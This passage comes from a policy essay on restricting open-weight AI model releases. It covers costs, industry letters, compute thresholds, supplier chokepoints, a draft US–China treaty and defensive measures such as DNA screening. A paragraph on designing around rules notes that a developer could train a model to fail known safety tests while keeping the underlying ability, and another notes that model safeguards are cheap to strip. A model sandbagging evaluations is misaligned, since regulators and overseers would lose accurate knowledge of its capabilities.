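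*Position* (2025) proposes a partial substitute. Any laboratory that releases a frontier model would also have to publish a small "analog" model, distilled from the large one and trained with the same data and objectives. Researchers would study the small model, and the laboratory would apply what they learned to the large one.

This could work well for problems that appear in models of every size, such as flattering users. It would probably work less well for the abilities that justify a release limit, because a small analog model may not have them. If the analog does have a dangerous ability, the mandate would make that ability public, so the laboratory would have to test the analog too before releasing it.

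### What cheaper models are worth

Users of open models save money, and the reported savings are large. Straight Arrow News reports that Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase use Chinese open-weight models that cost 60 to 90 per cent less to run than American alternatives. Coinbase's chief executive said that switching had helped cut the company's AI spending nearly in half even as usage grew. These are companies' own accounts, and firms whose switch went badly have less reason to announce it.

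Nagle and Yue made a broader estimate in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), using data from the model router OpenRouter. Closed models handled about 80 per cent of tokens, although they cost six times as much as open ones on average. They calculated that moving customers from closed models to open ones that were both cheaper and better would have cut average prices by more than 70 per cent. Extending this to the whole market, they estimated a saving of $24.8 billion for 2025.

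That figure is an estimate of savings customers missed, so it is a poor measure of what a release limit would take away. The calculation also extrapolates from one router and assumes that price and benchmark scores capture most of what customers want. Nagle advises the Linux Foundation, which campaigns for open models, but that is no reason to reject the calculation.

Most of the savings also come from models that a narrow limit would probably not cover. Straight Arrow News reports that Chinese models cost as little as 18 cents per million tokens, while comparable American ones cost about $4. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, which is much more likely to be restricted. Someone who uses a cheap model to sort customer emails could keep using it even if a limit blocked the release of K3's successor.

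Even so, people who never use an open model might pay more. In setting prices, OpenAI and Anthropic have to consider what a customer could get by downloading a model and running it elsewhere. If a limit kept the best models closed, that alternative would fall further behind their products each year, and they could charge more. How much more would depend on how strongly the closed laboratories competed with each other.

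### Tools that acquire new purposes

Once a government has made companies build a system for refusing dangerous models, officials can use it for other things. Web filtering in Britain followed a similar course. In 2004 the internet provider BT introduced Cleanfeed to block child abuse images. Seven years later, film studios persuaded the High Court to order BT to use the same technology against Newzbin2, a site that linked to pirated films. The judge could reasonably treat the order as practical because BT had already built the system.

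The same could happen to a hub's blocklist. Software that compares uploads with a list of hashes can flag a model that mocks a president as easily as a stolen hacking model. In a country without independent courts, a government that controlled the list could suppress any model it disliked, and the uploader might learn only that the file had failed a safety check.

*Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this risk central to its case against restrictions. It argues that the greater present danger is to innovation and liberty if the government favours one kind of AI development over another. It also values open models as a check on official interference with access to information. The argument is stronger against broad discretion than against a rule that covers a handful of models for reasons a court can examine, though Newzbin2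 shows that a system introduced for one purpose may later be used for others.

### The letters of July 2026

In July 2024 the NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended against restricting the publication of weights at that time. It asked how much risk open models added beyond closed models and existing technology, and wanted the government to gather evidence and be ready to act if that risk grew. Models have become more capable in the two years since, so its judgement of the risk is out of date, but regulators still need to make the same comparison.

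After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, reports that Washington might ban Chinese models prompted two letters within three days. The Little Tech Association, a new group of start-ups, wrote one of them on 22 July. The Indian Express counted more than 200 signatories, while The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reported nearly 200. Suhail Doshi, a member who founded the start-up Particle, predicted that a ban would mean "hundreds of companies that instantly die". He gave no figures to support this warning. The association asked for targeted safeguards, so its members might accept a narrow limit that left cheap models available. A White House official called reports of a ban "baseless speculation".

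The second letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, came from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations on 24 July. It argues that open weights lower costs, increase competition and give customers more control over their data. It concedes that they carry "real and distinct risks", but opposes prohibition and calls for protections tied to demonstrated harms.

By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, according to Microsoft. Many are companies whose help a government would need to enforce a limit, including the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, the compute providers CoreWeave and Lambda, and the hubs Hugging Face and GitHub. At least nine of the signatories offered Meta's Muse Spark Open to customers in October. Companies that signed could still obey a law they oppose, but few are likely to enforce a limit eagerly. CrowdStrike also signed, a few months before it reported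 attacks that used DeepSeek's model.

Anthropic did not sign. In his statement, Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says Anthropic has never advocated banning open weights as a category. He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

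Amodei and the letter's signatories therefore agree about blanket bans but disagree about when to intervene. If regulators wait for a demonstrated harm, copies of the model will be circulating by the time they act, but if they act on test results, they may block a model that would never have hurt anyone. Mandatory testing becomes a release limit in practice if developers are barred from publishing a model that fails.

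They also disagree about whether wide access favours defenders. The letter argues that if more defenders have capable models, they will find and repair more vulnerabilities. Amodei doubts that this holds generally. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Software companies can often repair a flaw within days, so the same degree of openness could be beneficial in cybersecurity and dangerous in biology. DeepSeek's framework allows for that difference because it assesses each area separately.

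Others who favour limits argue mainly that nobody can undo a release. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out that users can remove a model's safeguards with minimal effort. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (March 2026), Transformer put the strongest open models about 15 per cent behind closed ones in performance and said the gap could keep shrinking. Irreversibility is a good reason to test models before publication, but it does not by itself show where the threshold should be, since publishing a harmless model is just as irreversible.

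Some people who want to restrict Chinese models don't object to open weights. In a proposal published by his office, Senator Tom Cotton recommends a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models, but he also wants the United States to nurture its own open ecosystem. A release limit would hinder that ecosystem if it stopped American laboratories from publishing their best models.

Each side has money at stake. Open models can increase demand for Nvidia's chips, as Shepard (2026) notes, and Nvidia is buying Hugging Face. Start-ups want cheap models to build on. Closed laboratories could gain from rules that make it harder for competitors to release models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has warned that such rules could amount to regulatory capture. But commercial interest doesn't fully predict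 what a company will say. Google and OpenAI both sell mostly closed models, yet they signed the letter within days of that article, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

### Countries that cannot train their own models

The United States and China have received most of the world's AI compute since 2022, and few other governments have much chance of training a frontier model. Open weights let other countries adapt a strong model to their own language and laws and run it on their own servers. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes such control as a widely shared priority, and Canada's 2026 national AI strategy presents open-source AI as an alternative to depending on a few proprietary systems.

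Several countries have already used open weights in this way. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national projects built wholly or partly on models from the French company Mistral, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland. In 2024, the NTIA thought that making weights available could strengthen America's relations with allies and developing countries, and that either openness or restriction could further fragment the internet.

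A downloaded model does not make a country fully independent. The Centre for Future Generations warns that uncritical use of Chinese open weights replaces one dependency with another. The new dependency is looser, because a country can keep running a model after its developer stops publishing, but the country still relies on someone else for the next version.

Supporters of a limit can reply that a narrow threshold would leave nearly all of this unaffected. The table applies three possible thresholds to open models whose training compute can be estimated. The figures use the earlier approximation from weights and tokens, and the Kimi K3 figure is still an assumption.

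| Model | Estimated training compute | Above 10^24? | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 5 × 10^23 | No | No | No |
| Kimi K2 | 3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K3 | 3 × 10^25 (assumed) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |

The Mistral models behind the national projects would probably fall well below a threshold of 10^25 training operations. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, uses about 13 billion weights for each token, so Mistral would have had to train it on about 130 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. That is more than eight times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1.

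Counting restricted models understates the effect, though, because people tend to want the best ones. A limit that covered only Kimi K3 and a few others could still affect a large share of future use. It would also cover every fine-tuned version, including versions for languages the original developer never considered.

The poorest users would rarely run the largest models themselves. Renting enough chips for Kimi K3 costs about $52,000 a month, which is too much for a village school, though a government ministry could afford it. The poorest users would lose out indirectly, because they rely on small models that developers distil from large ones to run on cheaper hardware. If a laboratory kept the large model private and forbade distillation, outsiders might have to wait longer for a good small model in their language.

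A high threshold also means less enforcement. A limit at 10^26 operations would stop none of the five models in the table, so their users would lose nothing. As better algorithms let later models reach the same capability with less compute, a regulator can keep the threshold high and miss those models, or lower it repeatedly and cover more small developers.

Using compute only to decide which models to test would be less crude. A developer whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train would have to submit it for testing, but could publish it if it passed. This would delay the release of harmless large models but not block it. The rule would still miss a dangerous model trained with less compute, and a test might overlook an ability that appears only after fine-tuning.

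### What safeguards give up

Published criteria would let developers predict decisions and let outsiders check whether a regulator applied the same standard to everyone. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, complains that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gives people more reason to adopt Chinese open models. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

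Developers can also design around a published rule. Nvidia made chips that stayed just under the American export thresholds, and a laboratory could stop training just short of 10^25 operations. If it knew the test questions, it could train its model to fail them without removing the underlying ability. A regulator could make this harder by publishing the areas it tests and the score that triggers a restriction, while keeping the questions secret. Developers would then have to trust that the questions were fair, or an independent reviewer would have to check them.

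Appeals help only people who use them. YouTube reported that its copyright filter made more than 720 million claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million, or 0.5 per cent, and won 60 per cent of those disputes. The undisputed claims may have included many mistakes that uploaders did not think worth contesting. A hobbyist with an obscure model may be just as reluctant to argue with a regulator, so a hub should not take few appeals as proof that its decisions are accurate.

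Allowing appeals need not weaken a limit much if the model stays private until the appeal ends, because a regulator can reverse a wrongful refusal but not a wrongful release. The delay still hurts the developer, because open models go out of date quickly. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, so a 30-day review would take up roughly a sixth of a model's time as the company's newest product. A rule that permitted publication whenever the regulator missed the deadline would protect developers better, but an understaffed regulator could then accidentally allow the release of a dangerous model.

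Research access carries a risk of leaks. Suppose a developer sends restricted weights to 1,000 approved researchers, and each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is 63 per cent. Meta's first LLaMA leaked within about a week under a system of individual approvals. Letting researchers run experiments on a secure server, without downloading the weights, would reduce the risk. They would lose some freedom, and whoever ran the server could see what they were studying. That might discourage research critical of the developer, so a university or public laboratory would be a better host than the developer itself.

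An expiry date would stop a restriction from lasting merely because nobody had reviewed it. It makes most sense for cyber capabilities, since defenders can use the time to repair vulnerable systems and comparable models may be public by then. For a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus, two years may be far too short, and a determined releaser could wait. A regulator could renew the restriction if the danger remained, but renewal can become routine. Congress set some surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, but repeated extensions kept them in force until March 2020. Requiring new test results for each renewal would make routine renewal less likely, and would also mean that a restriction lapsed if the regulator could not pay for the tests.

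## How far could the control points together hold back a determined releaser?

A determined releaser will look for the weakest control. The table shows how far each of the main controls could hold back the four kinds of releaser, based on the evidence in earlier sections. It assumes that a law already requires each company to act.

| Control | Careless uploader | Firm within the state's reach | Laboratory protected by another state | Thief or insider |
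|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | No effect: fine-tuning takes few chips | May stop it, but a direct order is simpler | Delays: it can smuggle chips or buy from Huawei | No effect: the training is over |
| Compute providers | No effect: the rental is too small to notice | Stop a run on rented chips, but not on its own | Delay: it has to train smaller models or train more slowly | No effect: the training is over |
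| Model hubs | Stop most: few will bother to look elsewhere | Delay: it can post the file on its own website | Inconvenience: it can use a domestic hub | Delay by hours if the file is unaltered, otherwise inconvenience |
| Inference hosts | Inconvenience: fewer people can try the model | May stop it if it fears losing customers | Inconvenience: it can sell access itself | Inconvenience: users can run the model without a host |
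| Payment companies and app stores | No effect: the model is free | May stop it if it needs the income | Inconvenience: it has domestic alternatives | No effect: there is nothing to sell |
| Penalties on the releaser | Stop most who know the rule | Stop it: it has staff and assets to lose | No effect unless its own government acts | May deter, but the state has to find the culprit |

Only chip and compute controls delay the protected laboratory much, probably by months rather than years if these controls caused the delays reported at Z.ai and Moonshot. No company in the table can reliably stop a thief who already has the file. The best defence against such a thief is the developer's own security, which has to prevent the theft.

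The four kinds of releaser can also help one another. A thief who can't find a hub to host the weights could give them to a laboratory in a country that allows their publication.

### When another control helps

Suppose that a releaser has to get past three controls in turn, that each stops half of all attempts, and that they fail independently. The share that gets through is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. Now suppose there is also a 30 per cent chance that a protecting state disables all three, for example by supplying chips, hosting the file and refusing to prosecute. The share becomes:

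0.3 + (0.7 × 0.125) = 0.3875, or 38.75 per cent

These numbers are invented, but they allow a comparison of different ways to improve the system.

| Change to the system | Share of attempts that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 38.75% |
| Add a fourth control that the state can also disable | 34.4% |
| Add a hundred such controls | 30% |
| Halve the chance of state protection to 15% | 25.6% |
| Add a fourth control that the state cannot disable | 19.4% |

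If one event can disable all the controls, a government can't bring the share below 30 per cent by adding more. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about techniques for keeping AI systems safe. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten, independently of each other, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, all ten fail one time in ten, just as a single technique would.

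The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent layers of defence and gives the example of vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infectious disease. Those measures work in different ways, so a problem with one need not affect the others. Controls on model releases are less independent. Several American controls depend on the legal authority of one agency, BIS, so a court ruling or a new president could remove them together. Hubs and hosts that use the same fingerprints would all miss a copy altered enough to avoid a match. More efficient training would weaken both chip and compute controls.

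Multiplying failure rates also makes sense only when a releaser must get past every control. Model hubs are alternatives, because a releaser needs only one of them. If three hubs each independently refuse half of all uploads, a releaser who tries all three has an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one accepts. Chip sales and chip rentals are also alternatives, so restricting rentals was mostly a way to make the ban on sales work.

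### Who would have to agree

Governments turn to suppliers partly because they can't get every capable developer to hold back. The central objection is that this replaces the need for agreement among developers with a need for agreement among suppliers and the states that govern them.

How many have to agree depends on the stage. The figures below for lithography, chip manufacturing and memory describe the industry in 2025. They come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

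| Stage | Suppliers | Governments with direct authority | If one supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML alone | Netherlands | Nobody else sells the machines |
| Manufacturing the most advanced chips | TSMC, with about 90% of the market | Taiwan | Most production stops |
| High-bandwidth memory | Two or three companies | South Korea, United States | Production falls until the others expand |
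| AI chip design | Nvidia, Google and a few others, including Huawei | United States, China | Some buyers switch, often to worse chips |
| Compute rental | Many | Any country with large data centres | The customer rents elsewhere |
| Model hubs | 11 in a 2023 count, plus ordinary file hosts | Almost any country | The releaser uploads elsewhere |
| Inference hosts | At least nine for Meta's Muse Spark Open | Almost any country | Customers switch, perhaps the same day |

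Only lithography, advanced manufacturing and memory are limited to a few companies. At those stages one company's refusal can be enough to block a releaser, who may need only one willing hub or host to publish the weights. But the companies with the fewest competitors are also the furthest from publication. ASML's lithography machines are used to make chips that a laboratory may use years later, and ASML cannot know which laboratories will publish weights.

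Defenders of supplier controls can reply that suppliers are easier to deal with than developers, because there are fewer of them at the stages that matter most and they are easier to observe. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies can probably find those with around 10,000. Chip exporters already apply for licences and keep records. This is a good argument about production, but it barely applies to publication, which needs no factory or large data centre.

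The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea all work closely with the United States, so Washington can organise a refusal at the narrowest stages of the chip supply chain without Beijing's consent. This has slowed Chinese laboratories, but they have kept going with smuggled chips and Huawei's chips. To stop them from publishing weights, Beijing would have to restrain its own companies. States do restrict models for their own reasons. China, for example, has drafted licensing rules for exporting the weights of its most advanced models, which ChinaTalk (2026) considers mainly a way to protect intellectual property. China may drop such a restriction when it no longer helps Chinese companies.

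Even a very good physical chokepoint takes a lot of political work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, yet nonproliferation has still required an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Chips, like uranium, are physical and hard to make, but weights are more like the encryption software of the 1990s. Gomes says American export controls failed to contain that software because people could copy the code.

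### A draft treaty between the United States and China

Some proposals would use chip controls to enforce an agreement between governments. An early example, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues' draft has 15 articles and covers verification in much more detail. It aims to prevent superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so it deals with the publication of weights only indirectly.

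The United States and China would have to join first. They would make up the initial Executive Council, which acts only by consensus, and other countries would join later. Taiwan could follow the rules without signing, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The main limits would be:

- Developers could train models with up to 10^22 operations without approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, an American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, would have to approve the run in writing.
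- Above 10^24 operations, training would be illegal, except for uses that the treaty's technical body considered safe, such as some medical ones.
- Anyone with more chips than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared and monitored facility.

These limits are far stricter than current rules. Kimi K2, from July 2025, used about three times the permitted compute. The American rule on remote access begins to apply at a capacity roughly 47 times the cluster limit.

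The draft is meant to stop anyone from training a model dangerous enough for its release to matter, but none of its articles bans publishing weights as such. Scher and colleagues warn that limiting training is no longer enough once a model is dangerous merely to run, and that controls on running models would be more invasive.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot feasibly prevent people from using models that are already public, and would ban only further training of those models that uses more than 10^23 operations. That limit would not stop people from removing a model's safeguards, which reportedly costs a few thousand dollars. At $3 per chip-hour, that money buys about 2 × 10^21 operations, too few even to require monitoring. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, someone with 16 undeclared H100s could reach the 10^23 limit in about 73 days.

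The draft restricts ideas more than a release limit would. Members could not publish, teach, fund or host prohibited research, which could include more efficient training methods and ways to train across scattered sites. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative, because better algorithms would otherwise make the compute limits useless.

By default, members would refuse to supply AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. If one of those countries tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its facilities. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that penalties may not be enough, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear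 programme despite sanctions.

The treaty would help with the protected laboratory because the state protecting it would be a member. But surprise inspections need the council's consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The other could still use its intelligence agencies or act alone, which is roughly what it could do without a treaty. The treaty would therefore reduce, but not eliminate, the chance that one state disables several controls at once.

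Such a treaty does not yet have political support, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes how it might be reached in stages, starting with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, then adding secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. Cooperation against thieves and terrorists may be easier, because neither government gains from them. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection by American and Chinese participants in a long-running dialogue, explores whether such cooperation is feasible.

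### What defenders can do with a few months

Without a treaty that covers everyone, restraint mostly just delays AI development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

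Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* recommends making good use of such intervals, which she calls "adaptation buffers", instead of trying to contain a capability permanently. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, a buffer lasts from the first demonstration of a capability until it is widely accessible, and society needs that time to build its defences.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, provides a simple mathematical model of who gains from the wait. While a developer withholds a model, skilled attackers and ordinary defenders each look for a substitute, through theft, distillation or a rival's release. Each has a constant chance of finding one in any short period. If the rate is λ per year, the chance that someone still lacks a substitute after *t* years is:

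e^(−λ*t*)

In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so attackers take about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute for the withheld model and defenders take about 1.43. After a year, 39 per cent of attackers and 50 per cent of defenders still have no substitute. Withholding the model would then deprive a larger share of defenders than of skilled attackers.

That does not mean the developer should release it. Commey points out that opportunistic attackers have few other ways to get a comparable model, so they gain nearly the full benefit from a release, and that one skilled attacker may do more damage than many defenders can prevent. Each of the four release policies in Commey's model is best under some assumptions. The rates are also assumed. A bigger limitation for release limits is that Commey assumes attackers and defenders find substitutes independently.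 When another laboratory publishes comparable weights, they all get a substitute at the same time.

A developer can also give selected defenders the model early and publish it later. For this to give them a head start, they must have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the public release comes after τ years, the chance of success under Commey's assumptions is:

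μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The table uses Commey's rate for attackers and three invented speeds for defenders.

| Average time defenders need | Release after 3 months | After 6 months | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 89% | 93% | 93% |
| 6 months | 35% | 52% | 64% |
| 2 years | 10% | 18% | 26% |

A delay helps only if defenders use it to prepare. If they need one month, a three-month delay gives them most of the benefit of a one-year delay, but if they need two years, even a one-year delay is usually too short. A delay of a few months therefore helps much more against cyberattacks than against a new virus, if Amodei is right about how long software repairs and vaccines take.

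A delay also matters less when comparable models are already available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), like the NTIA in 2024, describes judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds. By that measure, the delay from a release limit counts only until the next comparable model becomes public, which may be much sooner than the date the regulator chose.

### Controls at the point of harm

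Some defences work regardless of who has the weights. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build advanced systems, and that such control impedes beneficial uses as well as harmful ones. It recommends also reducing the harm a given capability does once it has spread.

Screening DNA orders is the clearest example. Companies that make DNA to order can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses and toxins, and check who the customer is. They can refuse a suspicious order whether the customer got help from an open model, a closed one or a textbook. Screening also works when a foreign government has protected the laboratory that published the model, so it is much closer to the independent fourth control in the earlier example.

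Screening still has some of the weaknesses of a model hub. Many companies screen voluntarily, but a customer may find one that does not, and some laboratories can make short pieces of DNA with their own equipment. Screening also depends partly on how capable public models are, because better AI can make dangerous sequences harder to recognise. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them, although updated software then caught most.

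But a mistake in DNA screening does much less harm than a mistake at a hub. A DNA company that misses an order supplies one customer, who still has to do difficult laboratory work with the product, whereas anyone can download and copy a model that a hub misses. DNA screening also burdens people who order DNA, most of whom already deal with regulated suppliers, rather than everyone who shares or uses a model.

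Other harms have no equally good checkpoint. Sexual deepfakes usually spread through websites and messaging services, so removing the images within 48 hours can limit the damage, but not from copies that people share privately. A cyberattack needs no physical ingredient that a supplier could withhold. Thousands of organisations must each repair their software, restrict access to important systems and watch for intruders. However long a laboratory delays its model, a small hospital with old equipment may never install a repair that a large cloud company may install within days.
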